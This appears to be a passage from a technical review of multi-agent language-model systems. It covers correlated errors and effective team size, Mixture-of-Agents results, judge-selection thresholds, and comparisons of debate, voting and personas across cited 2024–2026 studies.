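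Var(X̄) = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)r]

For a team of M independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective size of a team of N agents is N when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For values of r in between, adding agents moves the effective size towards 1/r, so a team with r = 0.5 can never have an effective size above two independent agents.

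Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply this formula to teams of up to 30 agents. (Maximilien Ringelmann found in the early twentieth century that people pulling a rope each contribute less as the group grows.) The agents answered independently, then debated for two rounds. The teams of copies used Qwen2.5-7B, and the mixed teams were split equally among Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

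On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult academic multiple-choice questions, the copies had r = 0.886, so thirty of them count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.886), or 1.12 agents. The mixed team had r = 0.735 and counts as 1.34. The other two tasks were GSM-Hard (word problems with numerical answers) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions).

| Task | 30 Qwen copies: r | Effective size | 30 mixed agents: r | Effective size | Estimated ceilings (copies, mixed) |
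|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.886 | 1.12 | 0.735 | 1.34 | 1.18, 1.86 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.542 | 1.79 | 0.426 | 2.25 | 1.74, 2.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.864 | 1.15 | 0.778 | 1.27 | 1.24, 1.80 |

The ceilings are estimates of the effective size that a team would approach as agents were added without limit, and for mixed teams they look too high. The curve behind the 1.86 ceiling predicts an effective size of about 1.80 for thirty mixed agents, but the measured size is 1.34. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the curve to small mixed teams and used it to predict larger ones, the average error was 27%, compared with 5–12% for copies. If r stayed at 0.735, the ceiling on MMLU-Hard would be 1/0.735, or 1.36.

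Agents on different models agreed less than agents on the same model, on every task and for every pairing of the three models, but they still agreed most of the time, so the gain from mixing was real but small. On MMLU-Hard, direct pairwise agreement in the mixed team, on the same scale as r, was 0.879 between agents on the same model and 0.834 between agents on different models. (These figures are higher than the 0.735 in the table because they use a different measure of agreement.) If all thirty agents ran on different models and every pair agreed at the 0.834 rate, the formula would give an effective size of 1.19, compared with 1.13 if every pair agreed at the 0.879 rate. Adding models from more developers can't bring the correlation below the level that models from different developers already share.

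Even this modest gain depends on which model is copied. Thirty copies of Ministral had effective sizes of 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56 on the three tasks, larger than the mixed team's on every task. The table's baseline is Qwen, whose copies were the least varied of the three models.

Effective size is also a weaker guide to accuracy than the derivation suggests. The formula describes whether agents are right or wrong together, but Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measured how varied the final answers were and calculated r from that. Under their measure, a 27–3 split between two answers counts as 1.38 agents, and a team that unanimously gives the right answer counts as one. On GSM-Hard, thirty Qwen copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing the others' counted as 6.10 agents, compared with 1.79 after debate. Their accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 26.4% after debate, and most of the extra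 variety consisted of different wrong numbers.

Mixing also had uneven effects on accuracy. The mixed teams scored 32.0% on GSM-Hard, against 26.4% for the Qwen copies, but only 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, against 57.9% for the copies. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions per task. The most likely reason for the lower MMLU-Hard score is that two of the three models were weaker on that task, and slightly more independent votes couldn't make up for that.

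### Where shared errors come from

Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

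In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, thin triangle, the circle through all three points can be much larger.

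Using different coding tools helped a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs delivered 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

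In coding tasks, some shared errors come from the task itself, because a hard or ambiguous instruction can cause mistakes whichever model reads it. Multiple-choice questions can have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Models also learn from overlapping text, so they can learn the same misconceptions. These causes are hard to separate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to science questions with high confidence, and suggests training biases, misconceptions and flawed questions as possible explanations. The study found too few shared mistakes to determine which mattered most.

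*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the problem. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise the match rate above chance even if the models shared no misconceptions, but matching errors do the same damage to a vote in either case.

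Models from different developers shared errors only somewhat less often than models from the same developer. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a bigger effect on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5.5 points more often. A designer who picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore end up with models that make unusually similar mistakes. Models from different developers can also have nearly identical errors. A model from Google and one from the developer Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

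Later measurements support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged text, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges under the formula for effective team size. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three together count as about 1.2 forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

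Pairwise correlations can even understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 frontier models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, all of them failed on the same question several times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

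### Choosing models by their mistakes

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

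p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors correlate at r = 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might reduce r to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, shared errors go back up to 9.5%.

Similarly, among 15 open models, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 on average) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. These judgments came from classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular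 models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

That makes it worth testing candidate models on a sample of the actual work and recording which items each one gets wrong. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tried this on multiple-choice tests, with teams of three drawn from eleven open models. Randomly chosen teams averaged 71.9% accuracy. Choosing the three most accurate models raised this to 74.7%, and also accounting for overlap in their errors and answer preferences raised it to 75.5%.

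## Choosing one answer from a mixed pool

Members that make different mistakes help a team only if the system can identify which of their answers to use. Studies of mixed teams reach opposite conclusions largely because they choose the final answer differently and compare the mixed team with different alternatives.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

The best-known argument for mixing models comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They used a form of blending in which an "aggregator" model works from several models' drafts, and the full version repeats this over three layers. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user instructions. A GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with GPT-4's, and the score is the share of wins, adjusted so that long answers get no advantage. Six open models working together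 scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by running a two-layer version twice. It scored 61.3% with drafts from six different models and 56.7% with six drafts from one model.

A year later, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result with the same six models, benchmark and aggregator. Self-MoA, which took all six drafts from the strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7%, while the mixed team scored 59.1%.

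The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues don't name the model behind their 56.7%, but another of their tables gives the same score when Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, the second-best model, writes all the drafts. When WizardLM, the best model, writes them, the score is 63.8%, which is higher than the score for six different models. The mixed pool therefore scored higher than repeated drafts from the second-best model but lower than repeated drafts from the best one, so the 2024 paper already contained the Self-MoA result.

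Li and colleagues also tried three small models, each specialising in one subject: general knowledge, code or mathematics. On each subject, six copies of the specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tested, though the lead on general knowledge was only 0.1 points. Choosing the right specialist requires knowing the subject in advance. When one team had to handle all three subjects, the two best mixtures beat copies of the best all-rounder by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

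Variety did help when the quality of the drafts stayed the same. Across about 70 combinations of models and temperatures, an increase of one standard deviation in the drafting models' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the subject, while an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of the drafts was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Adding a different model therefore helps only if it doesn't lower the average accuracy too much.

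### A threshold for the selector

In *When Agents Disagree*, Artem Maryanskyy proposes that the outcome depends on how well the last step picks. His argument uses three quantities:

- M, the team mean, is the expected quality of an answer picked at random from the pool.
- O, the oracle score, is the expected quality of the best answer in the pool.
- s, the selector quality, is how much of the distance from M to O the selector covers. If the chosen answer has expected quality Q, then s = (Q − M)/(O − M).

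A selector that picks at random has s = 0, and one that always finds the best answer has s = 1. Rearranging the definition gives

Q = M + s(O − M)

The designer could instead use the best model alone, with average quality B. Suppose B lies between M and O. The mixed team is better when M + s(O − M) > B, which means that s has to exceed

s* = (B − M)/(O − M)

For example, if the best model averages 0.70, the team 0.62 and the oracle 0.82, then s* = 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. A judge that covers 60% of the distance from the team's average to the oracle's achieves an average of 0.74, so the mixed team is worthwhile. If the judge covers only 20%, the average is 0.66, and the designer would do better with the best model alone.

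The formula for Q follows from the definition of s and holds for any selector, although Maryanskyy presents it as a modelling assumption. The actual assumption is that s is a property of the selector, so that a value measured on one team or task also applies to others.

That assumption is doubtful. Landesberg (2026) measured the same quantity, calling it "recovery", in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and picking the reply with the highest score recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. Overall, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, mostly because some prompts get better replies from every model. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of replies tied.

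Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when GPT-5 was asked to compare two replies directly, although 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy because one reply was deliberately bad. The improvement was less dependable with four candidates. In the worked example, a judge with s = 0.61 clears the threshold but one with s = 0.21 does not, so the same model could make a mixed team better or worse depending on how the designer asks it to judge the replies.

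### Three agents in five set-ups

Maryanskyy tested his idea on 42 tasks, six in each of seven categories, including coding, fiction and ethics. Three agents answered each task separately, and the system then produced one answer. A panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 compared that answer with the best answer from a run that used only Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means parity. The last column gives the win rates from two other judges that had no part in choosing the answers.

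| Team | Last step | Win rate | With separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

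Mixing models helped only when judges picked one of the answers, and picking one beat blending them on all 42 tasks. Maryanskyy concludes that designers should mix models from different families and have a judge select the answer.

The first column of win rates exaggerates the benefit because the same judges chose the winning answer and graded it. If they favored confident introductions, for example, they would choose an answer with one and then grade it higher for the same reason. With separate judges, the mixed team's lead over parity fell 64%, from 0.310 to 0.111.

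Some of that fall has another cause. The separate judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, declared ties in 77% and 50% of their comparisons, and ties pull every score towards 0.5. The blended answers, which no judge had selected, also moved 41% closer to parity. Even so, 0.611 is the safer estimate. (A third separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, declared a tie 99.6% of the time. Including it gives the mixed team 0.500, but that calculation seems to give no credit for ties, since it gives the copies 0.000 when every verdict on them was a tie.)

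The original judges also disagreed about whether the mixed team was better than the copies. Sonnet gave the mixed team 0.958 and the copies 0.500. DeepSeek, the only judge whose developer had no model among the agents, gave the mixed team 0.595 and the copies 0.619. DeepSeek slightly favored the copies on this comparison, although Maryanskyy writes that its verdicts show the same pattern as the other judges'.

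The team that replaced GPT-5.4 with Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, scored highest. Maryanskyy suggests that a weak answer makes the best one stand out. But he hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap removed GPT-5.4 as well as adding Haiku. The judges may simply have disliked GPT-5.4's answers or preferred the style of the two Claude models.

The experiment also never measured s, the share of the distance between M and O. In a pilot with eight tasks, the threshold was about 0.57, and Maryanskyy presents the win rates of 0.810, 0.496 and 0.179 alongside it. But a win rate against Opus is a different quantity from s, so they can't show which side of the threshold a selector was on.

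### What a judge can find among copies

The threshold formula treats the best model as fixed at B, even when the designer runs several copies and has a judge choose between them. Maryanskyy justifies this by assuming that copies produce nearly interchangeable answers, so even a perfect judge gains nothing. His evidence is that the copies scored 0.512 and that all 756 of the separate judges' verdicts on them were ties.

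This test should give a result near parity however much the individual answers differ, because the judges compared the best of three Opus answers with a baseline that was also the best answer from an Opus-only run. The unanimous ties are also suspicious. GLM-5 picked a winner in roughly six out of ten comparisons involving the other teams but in none involving the copies, even though the tasks included poems and short fiction. That would make sense if the judges were often comparing an answer with itself.

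Experiments with a single answer as the baseline find plenty to choose between:

- *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had a judge pick from several responses by one model to open-ended questions, and a different model graded the choice. Picking from four responses gained 7.8 points over taking one, and picking from 40 gained 17.2. The average response got no better as the pool grew, so the gain came from the picking.
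- When Li and colleagues asked the aggregator to pick the most consistent of six WizardLM drafts, the score was 60.2%, compared with 53.1% for WizardLM alone.
- *BOSS* (2026) applied different selectors to identical sets of answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the most common answer scored 58.4%, one judge scored 59.1%, and a judge that compared answers repeatedly in random order scored 60.3%.

The formula therefore needs a fairer alternative. Let H be the oracle score of a team of copies. With the same judge, the copies deliver B + s(H − B), and the mixed team wins only when

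s > (B − M)/[(O − M) − (H − B)]

If the best of the three copies averages H = 0.75 in the worked example, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.08/0.15, or 0.53. If H reaches 0.82, the same as the mixed team's oracle score, the threshold is 1 and mixing can't help even with a perfect judge. (This supposes that the judge is equally good with both pools. Copies' answers may be harder to tell apart.)

Gains from copies also undermine Maryanskyy's account of the original dispute. He hypothesizes that Li and colleagues' mixed team lost because blending has an s of about zero, while the extra layers in Mixture-of-Agents raised s above the threshold. But the team's six models averaged 37% individually, and the best, WizardLM, scored 53.1%. If blending were no better than a random pick, the mixed team would have scored about 37%. It scored 59.1%, more than any of its members. It lost only to blended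 copies of WizardLM, which scored 65.7% rather than the 53.1% that Maryanskyy's assumption implies.

Both groups varied the last step, although Maryanskyy also states that neither did. In Li and colleagues' test, blending the drafts beat picking the most consistent one by more than five points, whether the drafts came from different models or from copies of one model. Wang and colleagues found that their aggregator did better when it wrote a new answer than when it chose a draft. These two studies used different models, tasks and graders from Maryanskyy's, and neither explains why blending did so badly in his. A designer can't assume that either blending or picking is always better.

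### Twenty-three models on hard science questions

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with checkable answers. They collected five answers per question from each of 23 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a set of science olympiad problems.

The study selected pools of up to 20 models in eight ways: by size, by family, by accuracy, by how little the models' right answers overlapped, by how much their wrong answers differed, by two combinations of accuracy and difference, and by asking GPT-5 to choose. The final answer came from a vote, from a judge model (gpt-oss-120b) that compared the answers in a tournament, or from a router, which chose one model for each question before any answer was generated.

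The comparison was stricter than Maryanskyy's because it applied the team's selection methods to five answers from the best single model in each pool. One answer was chosen either by a vote among the five or by a judge in a tournament. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the best model's score from 29.4% with one answer to 32.2% with a vote and 36.5% with a judge. The last figure is further evidence that a judge can improve accuracy by choosing among answers from copies of the same model.

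Most mixed pools scored below this baseline, despite using far more computing. A pool of 20 models supplied 100 answers per question, while the single model supplied five. The oracle score rose as pools grew, because another model can only add to the questions that at least one member answers correctly. But the systems' actual scores usually fell further below the best member's with each increase in pool size. The drop was steep for voting and judging and gentler for routing. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the deliberately chosen pools did even worse with a judge than random pools did.

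There were exceptions. When a judge chose the answer, pools of accurate models beat their best member by about two points on the olympiad problems and by less than one point on GPQA Diamond. Routing sometimes worked better when the models' right answers overlapped little, which makes sense because routing depends on models being good at different things.

Pools from a single family did best relative to their strongest member. They usually scored below that member, but by less than other pools did, and the Gemma pool often scored above it. This counts against the advice to mix developers, but some of this advantage may come from pool size. Scores fell as pools grew, and the Gemma, OLMo and gpt-oss pools had only two models each, while every pool chosen by accuracy or difference had at least three. A fair test would compare pairs from one family with equally accurate pairs from different families.

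The voting results may also understate how well mixed pools perform. The software compared text embeddings to decide which free-form answers meant the same thing. Different models may word a correct answer differently and split the vote. When Marjanović and colleagues loosened the matching rule on the olympiad problems, some mixed pools showed small gains.

### What the threshold explains

The threshold model explains the widening gap between potential and achieved scores. Suppose the designer in the worked example adds several weaker models, which lowers the team mean from 0.62 to 0.55 and raises the oracle score from 0.82 to 0.88. With s = 0.4, the quality of the chosen answer falls from 0.70 to 0.68. The larger pool gives a better answer only if s is above 0.54.

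Selectors may also become less accurate as the pool grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents' work were less accurate at identifying the one verified piece of work when it was mixed with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it was paired with one. Part of that drop is automatic, since more alternatives mean more ways to be wrong, but a judge's accuracy on pairs is still not a reliable guide to its accuracy on a pool of 20.

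Choosing one answer from a family of similarly capable models carries little risk. The family's mean score is close to its best member's, so a poor choice lowers the score only slightly. The possible gain is also smaller, because the models often succeed on the same questions.

Voting fits the model badly because its selector quality, s, depends on the team. If one strong model has the right delivery date and three weaker ones fail to account for Christmas Day, the vote does worse than a random pick, and s is negative for that order. If the weaker models are replaced, the same voting rule can have a high s. This dependence on the team is also why correlated errors, and the small effective team sizes they cause, matter so much for voting.

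The threshold also doesn't explain why mixed teams with a judge won in Maryanskyy's experiment and mostly lost in Marjanović and colleagues'. The choice of baseline probably explains some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a mixed team that scored 33% would beat a single answer from the best model (29.4%) but lose to the answer a judge picked from five by that model (36.5%). The tasks differ too. Several good essays can answer an ethics question, and judges can reward the one they prefer, but an exam question usually has one correct answer, which a judge may not be able to identify.

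Calculating s* requires M, O and B, which have to be measured on a sample of marked work. A designer with such a sample can directly test whether the mixed team beats copies of the best model when both use the same judge. The three quantities still help explain why a team disappoints. If O is barely above the copies' oracle score, a better judge won't make mixing worthwhile, and the designer needs different models. If O is high but the chosen answers are poor, the problem is in how the judge selects them.

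### Picking models from measured errors

Model descriptions are a poor guide to which models complement each other. Marjanović and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, with two models that other developers had made from the same base, one for physics and one for chemistry. Llama-3.1-8B did better on science questions overall, including physics and chemistry.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* instead selects teams from their results on a sample of marked questions. For every pair of models, it counts the questions that both got right (a), both got wrong (d), only the first got right (b) and only the second got right (c). The overlap between their errors is Yule's Q:

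(ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 10, and each is the only one right on 15. The overlap in their errors is (60 × 10 − 15 × 15)/(60 × 10 + 15 × 15), or about 0.45. A value of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 is the maximum. A second measure compares how the models spread their probability over the answer options, since two models can both be wrong without favouring the same wrong answer.

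The method then looks for the team of three with the best combined score. Accuracy has a weight of 1, low error overlap 0.13 and different answer preferences 0.05, so a model is rarely chosen just for being unusual. The small average gain reported earlier came from only three of the seven tests, where the gain averaged 1.9 points. On the other four, the method chose the same team as a rule that considers only accuracy. On six further tests not used to tune the method, the average gain was 0.3 points. A few hundred marked questions were enough to pick a good team, but all the tests were multiple choice and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

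The best rule can also change with the task. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, compared ways of choosing four models from pools of 10 and 32. In one experiment, the pool held ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different training, and the chosen models took turns criticising and revising a shared draft. Each team started with the two strongest models and added either the models with the most similar abilities or those with the most different ones:

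| Test | Most similar abilities | Most different abilities | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.5% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

The team of similar models did better in mathematics and the team of different models did better in programming, though neither programming team beat the best single model. Cao and colleagues recommend selecting models by measured ability, which gave the best results across their experiments, but these figures show why ability should be measured on the intended task and with the intended way of combining answers.

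When agents have different jobs, mixing models can also save money, because the easy jobs don't need an expensive model. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries out combinations of models and prompts for each role and keeps those that give good results for their cost. With a supervisor in charge, its mixed team averaged 70.4 across five benchmarks. The strongest same-model team, in which every agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with optimised prompts, averaged 69.8 and cost nearly seven times as much. The mixed team's higher average came mostly from one mathematics benchmark. On the other four, it averaged 67.4 and the DeepSeek team 67.7, so its main advantage was similar quality at a much lower price.

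## Mixed teams and personas at equal computing cost

Agents in a group chat can read each other's work and change their minds, unlike agents that answer separately. If mixing models or personas makes a team better, the benefit may well come from this exchange, since two agents that reason alike have little to tell each other. Ferreira and colleagues tested that idea on 23 open-weight models from eleven developers, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In more than 5,500 runs, the models did arithmetic, solved school word problems (GSM8K), answered academic and common-sense multiple-choice questions (MMLU and CommonsenseQA) and wrote short biographies of computer scientists. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because large ones get nearly everything right on such tests, which leaves debate little to improve.

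### Three debaters against nine separate answers

Ferreira and colleagues paired every debate with a vote over the same number of separate answers. Three agents give three answers in each of three rounds, and the majority among the last three becomes the team's answer. The control takes the majority among nine answers written from scratch, all by the same model or, for a mixed team, three by each member. A debate therefore uses six of its answers only to inform the last three, while the control counts every answer as a vote. Averaged over the 23 models, with all debaters in a team running on the same model, the scores were:

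| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (correct share of checkable claims) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets where the models had room to improve. It tied with the vote on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and lost to it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Some of debate's lead over a single agent may come from three agents having more chances to produce a readable answer, rather than from better reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 49% on MMLU in debate but 17% alone, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and suggests that it gave unreadable answers.

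The biography result is weaker evidence. Majority voting doesn't work for biographies, so the control's score pools the claims from all nine drafts, while the debate's score pools claims from three. The control also doesn't produce a single finished biography.

Debates corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through the fifth. However, voting was at least as accurate as debate when both used the same number of answers.

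Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a different control, in which agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. This separates the effect of reading other agents' messages from the effect of revising. Teams of ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model did no better with debate than with solitary revision, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the share the team's vote got right. Agents often dropped correct answers to join the majority.

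### Counting what the agents read

Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers, and the two sides generated almost the same amount of text. But debaters also reread each other's work, so a debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. (Reading usually costs less per token than writing, so the bill may not rise by the full 3.4 times.)

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and each rereads everything from earlier rounds, the number is

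k = KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. For three agents and three rounds, k = 9 + 27r. With the 100-token question and 500-token answers used earlier, r is 5/6 and k is 31.5. The measured ratio of 3.4 implies nearly the same figure, about 31 answers. Matched on total tokens, the vote would have had more than three times as many answers as it got.

More votes bring diminishing returns, so the stricter comparison may not change the scores much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Three rounds of debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 answers scored about 58% with 13,982. Unlike the difference in token use, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

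Other comparisons are also close. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), which included larger models, a simple vote among five copies of Qwen-32B matched three rounds of debate on two of three tests and scored 0.7 points higher on the other. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

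The choice of baseline also affects results in older work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed five published studies in which multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those comparisons, the lead disappeared when the baseline was several sampled answers instead of one. His wider collection of nine studies leans towards sceptical work, so it can't show how often multi-agent systems help in general.

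### Mixed teams against votes over their own members

The results so far concern copies of one model. To study mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues classed 19 of the models as strong (at least 85%), middling (60% to 85%) or weak (below 60%) based on accuracy when working alone. They then built 80 teams of three different models, covering every combination of strengths.

Across the four tasks with automatic marking, these teams averaged 88.4% when they debated. Votes over nine separate answers from the same members averaged 89.4%. The gap was 1.04 points before rounding, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.61, and 0.93 points on a second set of problems. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 pairings of team and task, and tied or scored lower in the rest. Giving stronger members' votes more weight widened the gap to 1.35 points.

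The members' ability mattered far more than the choice between debating and voting:

| Members | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

One strong model with two weak ones did at least as well as three middling models. A likely reason is that the strong model gives the same right answer repeatedly, while the weak models' wrong answers vary.

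Debate lowered accuracy mainly in the weaker teams. Teams of only strong models gained slightly but significantly from debating, and teams of five agents drawn from four models showed no overall difference. With only capable models, debate seems to have made little difference to accuracy while using more computation.

In 19 pairings of team and task, mixed teams of weak and middling models that debated beat their best member by ten points or more. In those cases, voting among the same models produced an average gain of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise people with small models to combine the answers of different models by voting.

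The comparison doesn't fully support that advice, because it sets nine answers from the team against one answer from its best member. Voting among copies of one model can produce gains of this size too. On MMLU, voting over nine answers raised LFM2.5-8B from 61% to 79%, Granite-4.1-8B from 67% to 82% and Ministral-3-8B from 64% to 78%. The mixed vote would have to beat a vote over nine answers from the best member to show that mixing caused the ten-point gains.

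### The cost of a persona

Personas are an easier way to make agents different than mixing models, since every agent can run on the same model. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric personas, including a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a Gothic novelist and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Teams with very different personas scored lower than teams with none. Either the differences between personas hurt the debate, or using personas at all did.

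To separate these explanations, they built a ladder of 11 teams for each model, from nearly identical personas to very different ones. The model turns each persona's description into a vector, and the three vectors in a team have pairwise cosine similarities a, b and c. The team's diversity is the determinant of the similarity matrix:

D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

D is 0 for three identical personas and 1 for three with nothing in common. If all three pairwise similarities are 0.9, D is 0.028, and if they are all 0.5, D is 0.5. Fifty personas make 19,600 possible trios. The ladder has eleven steps, from the trio with the lowest D to the trio with the highest.

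If differences were the problem, the bottom step should have done the least damage. It did the most. The figures below are changes in percentage points compared with a debate without personas:

| Task | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Ferreira and colleagues call this a "persona tax" because playing any persona makes a small model less accurate, though using varied personas recovers part of the loss. They suggest that agents with similar personas tend to make the same mistakes, while agents with different personas make different mistakes, which a vote can remove.

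Their own measurements give that explanation little support. Agents disagreed no more in the first round at the top of the ladder than at the bottom. The ladder changes which personas a team has as well as how similar they are, and how much each persona hurt performance varied over a range of 21 points. The most similar trios consisted of characters who judge everything by a single measure, which may be a particularly poor way to answer quiz questions. The experiment shows that these personas usually hurt and that making them more alike didn't help, but it is less clear that diversity caused the recovery.

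The loss tended to be smaller in stronger models, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between capability and robustness to personas. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model, scored higher with very different personas than with a vote over nine plain answers (87% versus 83% on MMLU and 91% versus 89% on CommonsenseQA). The effect on individual models could be large in either direction. On arithmetic, the most different personas cut Ministral-3-8B's debate score from 96% to 54% and raised Phi-4's from 66% to 93%.

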